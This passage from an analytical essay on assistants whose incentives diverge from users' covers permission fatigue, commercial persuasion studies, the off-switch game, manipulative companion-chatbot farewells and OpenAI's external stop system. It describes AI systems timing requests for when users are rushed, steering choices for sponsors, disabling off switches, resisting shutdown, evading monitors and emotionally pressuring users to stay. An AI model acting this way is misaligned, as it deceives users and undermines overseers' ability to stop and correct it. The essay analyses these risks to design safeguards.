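The simplest safeguard is for users to mention what the assistant didn't ask about. If the assistant left out sound, the first headphone buyer could answer "comfort, but sound matters more", and any recommender that took the whole answer into account would choose A. Li's simulated users couldn't do this, and real users can do it only if they notice that something is missing. A plain table of every feature on which the products differ would help them notice, as long as the sponsor doesn't decide what goes into it.

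Neutral questions work too. Li tried calculating the most a user could lose, given their answer, and asking a second, neutral question whenever that loss could exceed 0.05. Targeted questions needed this follow-up in 60 percent of cases. The average loss fell to 0.0008, which was no better than asking the neutral question from the start. An assistant whose objective differs from the user's has no reason to choose neutral questions by itself, but outsiders can check whether it does. Anyone with the catalog can see, without knowing anything about the user, that the headphone question covers battery life, which is the same for both products, and omits a feature on which they differ widely.

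A second source helps only if it collects the user's preferences itself. When Li gave the same questions and answers to another company's model, that model made the same choice as the first in all 120 cases. Its independence from the sponsor didn't help because the questions and answers were already one-sided.

An and colleagues also suggest letting users set an "asking budget", which limits how often the assistant can interrupt them with questions. If the operating system enforced this limit, it would hold whatever the assistant's objective was. But the limit could also lead the assistant to act when it would otherwise have asked. In the numerical example, the sponsored assistant asks about a message with a goal probability of 0.5. With no questions left, it can only act or wait, and the bonus leads it to act. The budget therefore needs a second rule, also enforced from outside the assistant,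 that requires the assistant to wait once it has no questions left.

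## Choosing the moment and the manner

A question that is welcome during a pause can be a nuisance in the middle of a sentence, and people answer a polite question differently from a curt one. Under Principle 3, designers should time services by the state of the user's attention, and under Principle 10, the assistant should show the courtesies people expect of a benevolent assistant. Good timing and courtesy make the user more receptive, which is good for the user only if the assistant has something worthwhile to offer.

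### LookOut's attention model

LookOut needed to offer help after the user had read a message but before they opened the calendar by hand. To find a suitable delay, Horvitz added code that measured how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves.

The delay grew with the length of the message, roughly following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for short messages, steep in the middle and flat again for long ones. In the sample Horvitz plots from one user, the longest messages are around 2,500 bytes (some 400 words) and the delays stay within ten seconds. He doesn't explain the curve, but perhaps people skim a long message for the date and stop once they find it. He planned to study whether ambiguous or complicated dates made people take longer.

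LookOut came with a default timing model based on these measurements. It could also learn a model for an individual user by recording the size of each message and the time before the user called the scheduler, then fitting a series of straight lines to the data. Users could instead set a fixed delay.

The simplest way to use such a model is to decide whether to offer help and then hold the offer until the user is likely to be ready. Horvitz also suggests making the utilities depend on time. Deep focus on another task raises C, the cost of an unwanted action. If it doubles C from 0.9 to 1.8 for the imaginary user in the earlier example, the action threshold rises from 0.6 to 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. At a goal probability of 0.7, LookOut would then wait to act until the user was less absorbed.

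Recent studies support waiting for a pause. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers for five days as an assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about their code. The programmers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions made just after they committed a finished change to the project. They dismissed 62 percent of those made after they declined an edit by the AI. Timing may not fully explain the dismissals, since people who have just rejected one suggestion may not want another from the same source. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that the boundaries between tasks were generally the best times to intervene. Of the 398 interventions in that study, 53 percent led to useful engagement and 12 percent disrupted the programmer's work.

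### The same model with a different goal

An attention model estimates how absorbed the user is. An assistant that shares the user's goals uses this estimate to avoid interrupting, but the same estimate also shows when the user is least likely to read a request carefully.

Suppose the restaurant chain's version of LookOut asks for permission to hold a table with a nonrefundable deposit. The user doesn't want the table. They will refuse the request if they read it, but approve it if they don't. Approval lowers the user's utility by 0.1 and earns the chain 0.3. The assistant adds the chain's earnings to the user's utility, so it counts each approval as a gain of 0.2, before subtracting for the interruption.

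| | During a break | In a rush |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user reads the request | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the user approves | 20% | 80% |
| Cost of the interruption to the user | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Assistant's expected gain | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| User's expected loss | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A loyal assistant would never make this request, but the sponsored assistant does best by making it when the user is in a rush, even though it gives full weight to the user's annoyance. A more accurate attention model would make this worse for the user, because the assistant could find those moments more reliably.

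The example assumes that hurried people say yes, but the programmers in the study by Kuo and colleagues mostly dismissed suggestions that came at a bad time. People may simply give whichever answer gets them back to work. They can dismiss a suggestion and carry on, but a permission prompt often halts the agent until they answer, and refusing may leave the job unfinished. An assistant that gains from approval would therefore have an incentive to present its offers as permission requests.

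### Approving in a hurry, and for the fiftieth time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on repeated prompts, though the company has a stake in the result. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

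Anthropic was promoting an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The company also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between the testers who had already answered 50 prompts and those who hadn't. But the rate was already low early in the session, which is a problem even without the decline.

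In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. They may examine plans more closely because plans come less often and concern the whole task.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who were prompted for every action approved 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones, while those who saw only the ten actions that an automated check referred to them approved 46.1 percent.

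Another group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They faced about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This rate is not directly comparable with those of other groups, because the rules had already settled some cases. When the actions blocked by the rules are included, 148 of 245 overreaching actions, or 60 percent, still went ahead. Perhaps people who had written rules felt the dangerous cases were already covered, although four-fifths of the rules only required the agent to ask.

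The evidence on time pressure is weaker because it comes mainly from self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". But three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

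People may also fail to notice when they stop paying attention. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Pattie Maes, who argued for delegating to agents in the 1997 debate, coauthored the study.

Users can't solve this by watching all the time. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) rejected confirming every step, and one said they would rather do the work themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), only two participants noticed that an agent had wrongly assumed the user was not a Washington resident, and one of them happened to be watching at the right time.

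Better signals can help people catch an agent's mistakes while they are busy with something else. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people do arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and made deliberate mistakes. An average of 2.51 errors remained when the agent sent ordinary chat messages, compared with 1.31 when Sidekick added a colored status display, spoken summaries and replays. Participants spent no more time checking with Sidekick. With a simpler display that showed text without changing color, the average was 2.32, and one participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". Chang and colleagues did not vary the workload, so their results don't show how much being busy reduces scrutiny.

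In Sidekick, a separate model compared screenshots and set the warning color. An agent whose goal differed from the user's would have reason to keep its own display green. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related criticism that, in current designs, agents surface their processing "on their own terms".

Such an agent could also benefit from asking too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval. It concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. A designer who wanted blanket permission could get it by making it tiresome to review each request.

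### What good manners are worth as evidence

After LookOut's animated character asked a question, it waited for an answer, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if none came. It waited longer if LookOut estimated that the user was more likely to want the service, or if it detected "hmmm" or "uh", which Horvitz treated as signs that the user was thinking. Waiting longer is considerate when the assistant only wants to help, but a salesman also lingers when a customer hesitates. An assistant that earned a bonus for each acceptance would have reason to stay on the screen longer, and the user would mistake this for patience.

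A courtesy is evidence of loyalty only if a disloyal assistant is less likely to show it. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be loyal or sponsored, and that either kind apologizes for 95 percent of its unwanted interruptions. An apology then leaves the probability that the assistant is loyal at 50 percent. Suppose also that when a rival's cheaper product is the better choice, a loyal assistant recommends it 90 percent of the time and a sponsored one only 10 percent. One such recommendation raises the probability of loyalty from 50 to 90 percent.

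The recommendation is informative because it costs the sponsored assistant a commission, whereas an apology costs nothing. Even a costly courtesy can mislead if the trust it earns is worth more later. An assistant might give up three $5 commissions so that the user follows its advice on a purchase that pays it $60. If the honest recommendations raise the probability of that sale by one third, the assistant gains $20 on average for the $15 it gave up. A courtesy is therefore informative only if it costs the assistant more than the user's trust is worth to it, and the user rarely knows either amount.

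### How much a persuasive manner can do

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect of an assistant's manner on real choices. They ran two preregistered experiments, with the predictions set down in advance, on 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. (The researchers later had to pay the price of the book in cash, but nobody knew this while the experiments were running.)

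A random fifth of the books on offer counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading language models, three American and two Chinese. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The score below is the average across participants.

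| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing search with chat made no significant difference. Instructing the models to persuade raised the rate 34 points above that of neutral chat with the same interface, so nearly all of the effect came from how the models talked about the books. The five models did not differ significantly.

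The models almost always praised sponsored books, but the tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats and warnings to the other books, or describing them so flatly that users had no reason to be interested. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely fabricated anything outright, so a user who fact-checked each statement would usually have found little wrong. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the associations don't prove which tactics caused users' choices.

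The labels and the advance warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had planned for samples large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, and ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, so they may have missed a modest benefit from labels. But most participants in the labeled condition still chose a sponsored book. Models instructed to hide their intent persuaded fewer people, and only 14.6 percent of participants noticed any bias.

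#### Did the steering do any harm?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book in each condition, and the differences were not significant. If the models had merely pressured people into choosing books they didn't want, more people should have taken the dollar.

This is good evidence that the steering did little harm in this experiment. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the books were no worse on average than the others, and participants didn't pay for them. A real sponsor may be selling something worse or more expensive, like the flights in the study by Wu and colleagues that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Equally effective steering would then cost users money.

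Participants also made the decision soon after the conversation, when the sales pitch could still affect how much they valued the book. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In each of the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search condition, it fell by an insignificant 1.2 points. Some of the people who gave up the book may have changed their minds about it, and others may have resented the manipulation.

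People in the chat conditions rated the experience more highly than people who used search did, though they were no more confident that the book suited them. So a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that nobody has steered their choice.

### Warmth and flattery

The models in that experiment promoted sponsors because they were instructed to, but a friendly manner can distort an assistant's advice without any such instruction. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with or flatter the user. The instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style were to use caring language and validate the user's feelings, "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend", while preserving all factual details. The loss of reliability was therefore an unintended side effect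 of the training.

Training can give a system an objective that diverges from the user's, even as a side effect. Suppose a user holds a false belief and tells a warm model that they want the truth. If the model agrees with them but answers correctly when a stranger asks the same question neutrally, it has the knowledge, but training has given it an aim that competes with the user's. If it gets both questions wrong, training has probably made it less accurate. The rise in sycophancy suggests that at least some of the problem is a competing aim rather than error.

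The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was also an unintended result of training that favored pleasing people over serving them. The model trained by Williams and colleagues is a clearer case of an objective that diverged from users' goals, because it gave harmful replies only to users who would reward such replies.

LookOut avoided this problem because its designers could make the character more apologetic without changing the classifier that estimated what the user wanted. In a language model, the same network produces both the manner and the judgment, so training that changes one may change the other.

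### Letting the user set the schedule

LookOut's fixed delay was cruder than its fitted curve, but it had the advantage that the user chose it. LookOut could have ignored this setting, so the operating system has to enforce the delay if it is to protect the user when LookOut's goals differ from theirs. Quiet periods and delivery schedules enforced this way also protect the user. In the restaurant deposit example, delivering requests only during breaks cuts the user's expected loss from 0.16 to 0.04. Some loss remains because the user still occasionally approves a request without reading it.

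An unanswered request should count as a refusal, or the assistant could benefit from requests that expire while the user is away. The user should also decide in advance what is urgent enough to interrupt a quiet period, because an assistant that decides this itself can interrupt at any time. Each delivery should have a limit on the number of requests, since a long queue at the end of a quiet period could bring back the fatigue seen among Anthropic's testers. The drawback is that useful help sometimes arrives late, and an agent that needs permission may sit idle until the next delivery.

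For people who didn't want interruptions, LookOut could put a red check mark on its icon in manual mode when it would otherwise have acted. When they had time, users could hover over the icon to see what LookOut proposed.

Manner is harder to control from outside. In the neutral chat condition, the models showed the books' original descriptions, and participants chose sponsored books about as often as they did with search. A shop or browser could display such descriptions itself, at equal length for every product, so that an assistant couldn't give the sponsor's product more space. The assistant could still add its own comments in the chat. Its courtesy would not make those comments more trustworthy, and its attention model would not protect the user from them, as long as the assistant decided how to use both.

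## Starting and stopping the assistant

Under Principle 6, designers should let users start and stop an assistant quickly and directly. Users may want to stop it because they find its timing or manner tiresome, or start it because it has missed something they need. Horvitz justifies the principle by pointing out that a system acting under uncertainty will sometimes start a service the user doesn't want and sometimes fail to start one the user does want. He doesn't consider a system that benefits from continuing.

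### LookOut's controls

LookOut's icon was always in the Windows system tray, the row of small icons at the edge of the screen. When the user clicked it, LookOut analyzed the message they were reading. A menu then let them schedule a meeting, organize one with other people, or make an appointment from text copied to the clipboard.

In manual mode, LookOut did nothing except show the optional red check mark and preview until the user clicked. A cautious user could therefore spend a week comparing LookOut's guesses with what they wanted before letting it act.

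Besides "go away", the animated character took "no", "nah" or "not now" as a refusal. The user could also dismiss it by closing the message or ignoring the offer.

Almost all these controls needed LookOut's cooperation:

| What the user does | What LookOut must do for it to work |
|---|---|
| Says "go away" | Recognize the refusal and withdraw |
| Ignores the offer | Keep track of the time and withdraw |
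| Chooses manual mode | Check the setting before acting |
| Hovers over the icon | Report accurately what it would have done |
| Clicks the icon | Provide the service requested |
| Opens the calendar by hand in Outlook | Nothing |
| Ends the program through Windows | Nothing |

Horvitz doesn't discuss ending the program through Windows, and a LookOut user would rarely have needed to. But if the restaurant chain ran the program, the program could treat "not now" as permission to ask again in ten minutes, and "go away" as a refusal of one particular branch. The user might not notice anything odd, because even an assistant working only for the user has to guess what "not now" means. Ending the program also ends any help the user wanted, but it requires no interpretation and works whatever the program's objective is.

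LookOut enforced manual mode itself by checking its own setting. The mode restricted the program's actions, but LookOut still had to read and analyze messages to know when to show the check mark. If Windows had instead kept LookOut from running until the user clicked, the user would have lost the check mark but would not have had to rely on LookOut to respect the setting.

The previews have a similar weakness. A sponsored program could preview sensible actions for a week and then behave differently once the user switched on an automatic mode.

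### The off-switch game

A system that can interfere with its own stop control may have a reason to do so even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, studies when a system would leave the control alone by modeling the problem as a game between a human and a robot.

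The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. The human gets U.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it proposes and waiting. The human then either allows the action and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets zero.
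- It can switch itself off, which also gives the human zero.

The robot's objective is the human's utility. Suppose it believes that U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its expected values are:

Acting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Deferring: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Deferring is better because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], the expected value of the larger of U and zero. This is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least zero, the value of switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by deferring, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

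The robot gains from waiting because of the human's knowledge of U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only half of 0.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. The robot leaves the switch enabled because it treats a press as evidence that the action was bad for the person it is trying to help.

That reasoning depends on a shared goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with economists' models of employers and employees and point out that their robot, unlike an employee, has no inherent conflict with the human. Its objective goes wrong only because nobody can specify the right behavior for every situation in advance. Like Horvitz, they give the user a stop control to correct mistakes.

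### Paying the system to run

Now suppose the system also earns a bonus b whenever the action runs, as the sponsored assistant did in the earlier calculations. If it defers, the action runs only 60 percent of the time:

Acting: 0.2 + b

Deferring: 0.6 × (1 + b) = 0.6 + 0.6b

Deferring is at least as good as bypassing the switch when 0.4b is no more than 0.4, so the system defers only when the bonus b is at most 1. At a bonus of 0.9, the system gives a lot of weight to the company's income but still leaves the switch alone, and the user gets the full 0.6. At 1.1, it bypasses the switch and the user gets 0.2.

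The change is more sudden than in Horvitz's calculation, where a growing bonus gradually lowered the action threshold. Someone watching the system at a bonus of 0.9 would see it defer every time, with no sign that a slightly larger bonus would make it stop deferring.

One can find the limit for other cases by subtracting the value of acting from that of deferring:

Advantage of deferring = P(U < 0) × (average harm − b)

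The system defers as long as the bonus is no larger than the average harm, meaning the average size of the loss when U is negative. How often harm occurs doesn't matter, because making harm rarer reduces the benefit of deferring and the bonus lost by deferring in the same proportion. Assuming no other plan would gain it more, a system with a bonus of 1.1 would bypass the switch even if 99 percent of its actions were harmful, since it would still gain 0.1 from each harmful action.

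This is mildly reassuring for serious harms. A bonus that would lead a system to bypass the user over an unwanted dinner booking might still leave it willing to defer over an emptied bank account. But the system has to know how bad the outcome would be. If it doesn't distinguish small harms from large ones, it will compare the bonus with their average and may bypass the user on all of them.

The form of payment also matters. If the company earns b only when the user wanted the action, it earns 0.6b on average whether the system acts or defers, so the system defers no matter how large the bonus is.

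### Users who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the user always makes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

They therefore also consider a user who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The probability that this user lets the action run is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). When β is close to zero, the user is almost always right, and as β grows, the user's choice approaches a coin toss. If the system's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

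Advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(C)

S, the average slope of the user's response, measures how much more likely the user is to allow an action as its value rises. P(C) is the probability that the user overrules the system's own best guess about what to do. The first term is larger when the system is uncertain and the user's choices depend strongly on U. The second is the system's expected loss if the user overruled it for reasons unrelated to U. The toddler's car has a small σ and a passenger with a small S, so it does better to keep driving.

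*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler treatment that doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on a particular pattern of mistakes. It describes the user by the probability of choosing correctly, which can differ between good and bad actions. The system then compares the expected loss from deferring when the user stops a good action with the expected gain when the user stops a bad one.

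Suppose the user in the running example is right with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.6r − 0.4(1 − r), or r − 0.4, which exceeds the 0.2 from acting only if r is above 0.6. A loyal system will therefore overrule a user whom it expects to be wrong more than 40 percent of the time. If it underestimates the user, it may do this even when deferring would be better.

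User errors also reduce the bonus that the system's deference can withstand:

| How often the user is right | Value of deferring, no bonus | Largest bonus at which the system still defers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0 |

A user who is right three times out of four is still well worth consulting, but a bonus a third as large as before is enough to make the system stop doing so.

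Not all mistakes have this effect. If a user approves everything, as people nearly do after fifty permission prompts, the action always runs, so deferring and acting are both worth 0.2 + b. The system then has no reason to disable the switch, however large the bonus, because the user never uses it. So when an assistant reliably asks permission, it may be because asking doesn't lower its payoff.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) presents a more recent version of the game, in which the system learns what the user likes. The user first sends the system a set of past choices, such as preferences between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The system estimates the user's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one, or let the user decide.

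Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the user sometimes makes mistakes and the system is certain of its estimate, deferring is never the system's best option. Even when the system is uncertain, deferring isn't always best. If consulting the user takes effort, a system that is certain won't defer even to a user who never makes mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect choices. A method that kept only a single best estimate of the user's tastes never deferred, whereas methods that included a measure of uncertainty did. They conclude that designers shouldn't build such systems from models without such a measure. However, they interpret every failure to defer as disabling the switch, even when the system merely keeps the old recipe, which few cooks would call resistance.

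In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a system uncertain about everything, and a company that wants a deferential assistant may have to accept a less useful one.

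All three papers assume that the system is trying to maximize the user's utility. They propose making the system uncertain about what the user wants, but this doesn't address a payment that the system is sure to receive. In the running example, if the user is always right, the limit on the bonus stays at 1 whether the system thinks harm is likely or rare.

### Putting the switch out of reach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that one could extend the game by penalizing the system for disabling the switch. If the penalty is c, acting is worth 0.2 + b − c, and the system defers to the user who is always right as long as b is at most 1 + 2.5c. A penalty of 0.2, for example, raises the limit on b from 1 to 1.5.

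With external enforcement, the system can't bypass the switch, so it can only defer or switch itself off. Deferring is better for it however large the bonus. This protects the user without changing the system's goal.

But the game also assumes that the system describes its proposals honestly. Suppose the switch is out of reach and the bonus is 1.5. If the system describes each proposal honestly, the user stops the harmful ones, and the system gets 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5. If it can instead make harmful proposals sound so attractive that the user approves half of them, a harmful proposal runs 20 percent of the time. The system gets 0.5 each time, which raises its total to 1.6.

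The user's expected utility falls from 0.6 to 0.4. That is still twice what they would get if the system could bypass the switch, so the switch is worth having. But a system that can't disable the switch may gain by persuading the user not to press it.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companion chatbots offer some evidence of this kind of persuasion. People use them for friendship, romance or emotional support, and often say goodbye as they would to a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than 50 percent of the longest conversations. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave and gives the chatbot a chance to reply.

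The researchers then tested how six popular apps used that chance. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prepared farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times with each app, and two of them independently coded the replies for emotional pressure:

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
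| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot, to demand an answer, and to hint at something the user would miss. Some chatbots described physically holding the user back.

Only about 3 percent of the manipulative replies ignored the user's goodbye, which a clumsy program might do by mistake. The rest responded to it. By the test that separates error from a divergent objective, this looks like divergence, because the user had just signaled what they wanted and the system used that information to work against them.

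The incentives fit too, since the five apps earn money from some mix of advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which benefit when people stay longer. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. But one such app is a weak comparison group, and the audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies, trained for them indirectly or just allowed them. Users also create Character.ai's characters, and some may have made a companion clingy on purpose.

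#### Staying with the exit in view

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. An "End Conversation" button appeared, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

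| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claimed to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Suggested the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Wanted to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

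Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say, and anger helped explain why people kept writing after all five replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they answered politely. When a chatbot said it was afraid of being alone and asked one person to stay, the person reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

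The button worked, and Jessie had no control over it. People still explained themselves to the chatbot before pressing the button, or didn't press it because they wanted to hear the rest. An external stop can't help while the system has talked the user out of using it.

The delays were short, at least in this experiment. The study also told participants to say goodbye when their time was up, so they hadn't chosen when to leave. It might be harder to delay someone who has a train to catch, and easier to delay a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for months.

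The promise of "one more thing" was the most effective reply and one of the least annoying. Only 4 percent of the people who wrote back after it reacted negatively, compared with 33 percent after the grabbed arm. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app, and coercive or needy language did the most damage. A company that tracked its figures would therefore have a commercial reason to remove the crudest tactics, but less reason to remove the teasing ones.

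LookOut's character just nodded and left. A designer who doubts that a chatbot will do the same could have the app end the conversation as soon as the user says goodbye. The user would miss the chatbot's pleasant farewell, but the app could show a standard one.

### Accepting a stop and enforcing one

In shutdown tests, some language models have sometimes interfered with the shutdown so they could finish a task. Developers can train systems to accept being stopped, or build a shutdown mechanism that works whether or not they accept it.

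Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires the models to accept being shut down by people. A system that does so willingly can finish saving a file, report which part of the job it has done, and make an orderly handover, whereas a sudden shutdown may leave the work in disarray. A willing system should also respond to an instruction to stop in places that no central switch reaches.

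Wängberg and colleagues list several ways to design a system that accepts being stopped. Besides making it uncertain about the user's goals, designers could make it indifferent to being stopped, keep it from learning that anyone can stop it, or make it prefer to be off.

Indifference deals most directly with the bonus. If the system received b even when the user stopped it, deferring would be worth 0.6 + b and acting 0.2 + b, so the bonus would no longer affect the choice. But the designers would have to know how large b was, which is hard if the system acquired it by accident in training. Keeping a language model ignorant of off switches would be difficult because so much of its training text discusses them. A system that preferred to be off would be safe but might not get much done.

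More generally, the training meant to make the system accept being stopped may also have given it an objective that conflicts with stopping. The company also decides whose stop commands the system learns to accept, so it could train a companion that stops immediately for its engineers but pleads with users who try to stop it.

#### OpenAI's Control Room

*Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI has built to stop research models' output from outside. The system tracks the jobs in which the models produce output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

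凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models under study. When they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

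If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. This reverses the incentive in the off-switch game, where the robot could disable the switch to carry on and earn its bonus. Disabling Control Room would stop the robot's output, along with that of every other job the system covers, and the robot would lose the bonus. A system that took this into account would gain nothing by attacking the switch, although it might still gain by hiding its behavior from the monitors.

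Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. It is part of a wider plan that OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains these models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

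External stops can still fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September an automatic shutdown at OpenAI didn't work, and a run continued for two and a half hours after staff acknowledged an alert, until someone stopped it by hand. An external stop doesn't need the system's consent, but engineers still have to test it and keep a second one ready. Because stops can fail, refusing requests when the control system fails is also a sensible precaution.

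#### Whose switch is it?

Control Room protects OpenAI, and indirectly the public, from a model whose behavior alarms the company. It wouldn't protect a user from a sponsored assistant that was doing what its provider wanted, because the company would have no reason to press the switch. OpenAI also handles its public services separately from the research jobs that Control Room covers.

Users need their own way to stop an assistant. For a program like LookOut that runs on the user's computer, the operating system can provide one. An assistant that runs on its provider's servers is harder to stop, because closing its window may hide it without stopping it. The user then has to cut off its access, for example by setting the email service to refuse its requests. The email service can do this without help from the assistant or its provider, unless the same company runs the email service and the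 assistant.

Stopping the assistant with an external control is often less convenient than telling it to stop in the chat. A chat command is usually enough, and it may leave the work in a tidier state. But if the assistant carries on, the user should be able to find the external control quickly, without asking the assistant where it is.

### Knowing when to press it

A stop control helps only if someone knows when to use it. In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the proposed action is worth, but real users often don't know what an assistant is doing. For example, the people who missed an agent's wrong assumption about where the user lived would not have pressed even a perfect off switch.

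OpenAI uses monitoring models for this purpose, since no person could follow every job. A user could run a separate program in the same way, provided that the assistant's provider didn't control what the program reported. The program would also have to recognize what the user would object to, which is easier when an agent reaches a forbidden website than when it recommends the second-best hotel.

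The email service could also make stopping the default by letting an assistant's access expire after an hour unless the user renewed it. The assistant would then stop even if the user noticed nothing wrong, but if renewals were frequent, the user would soon approve them without reading.

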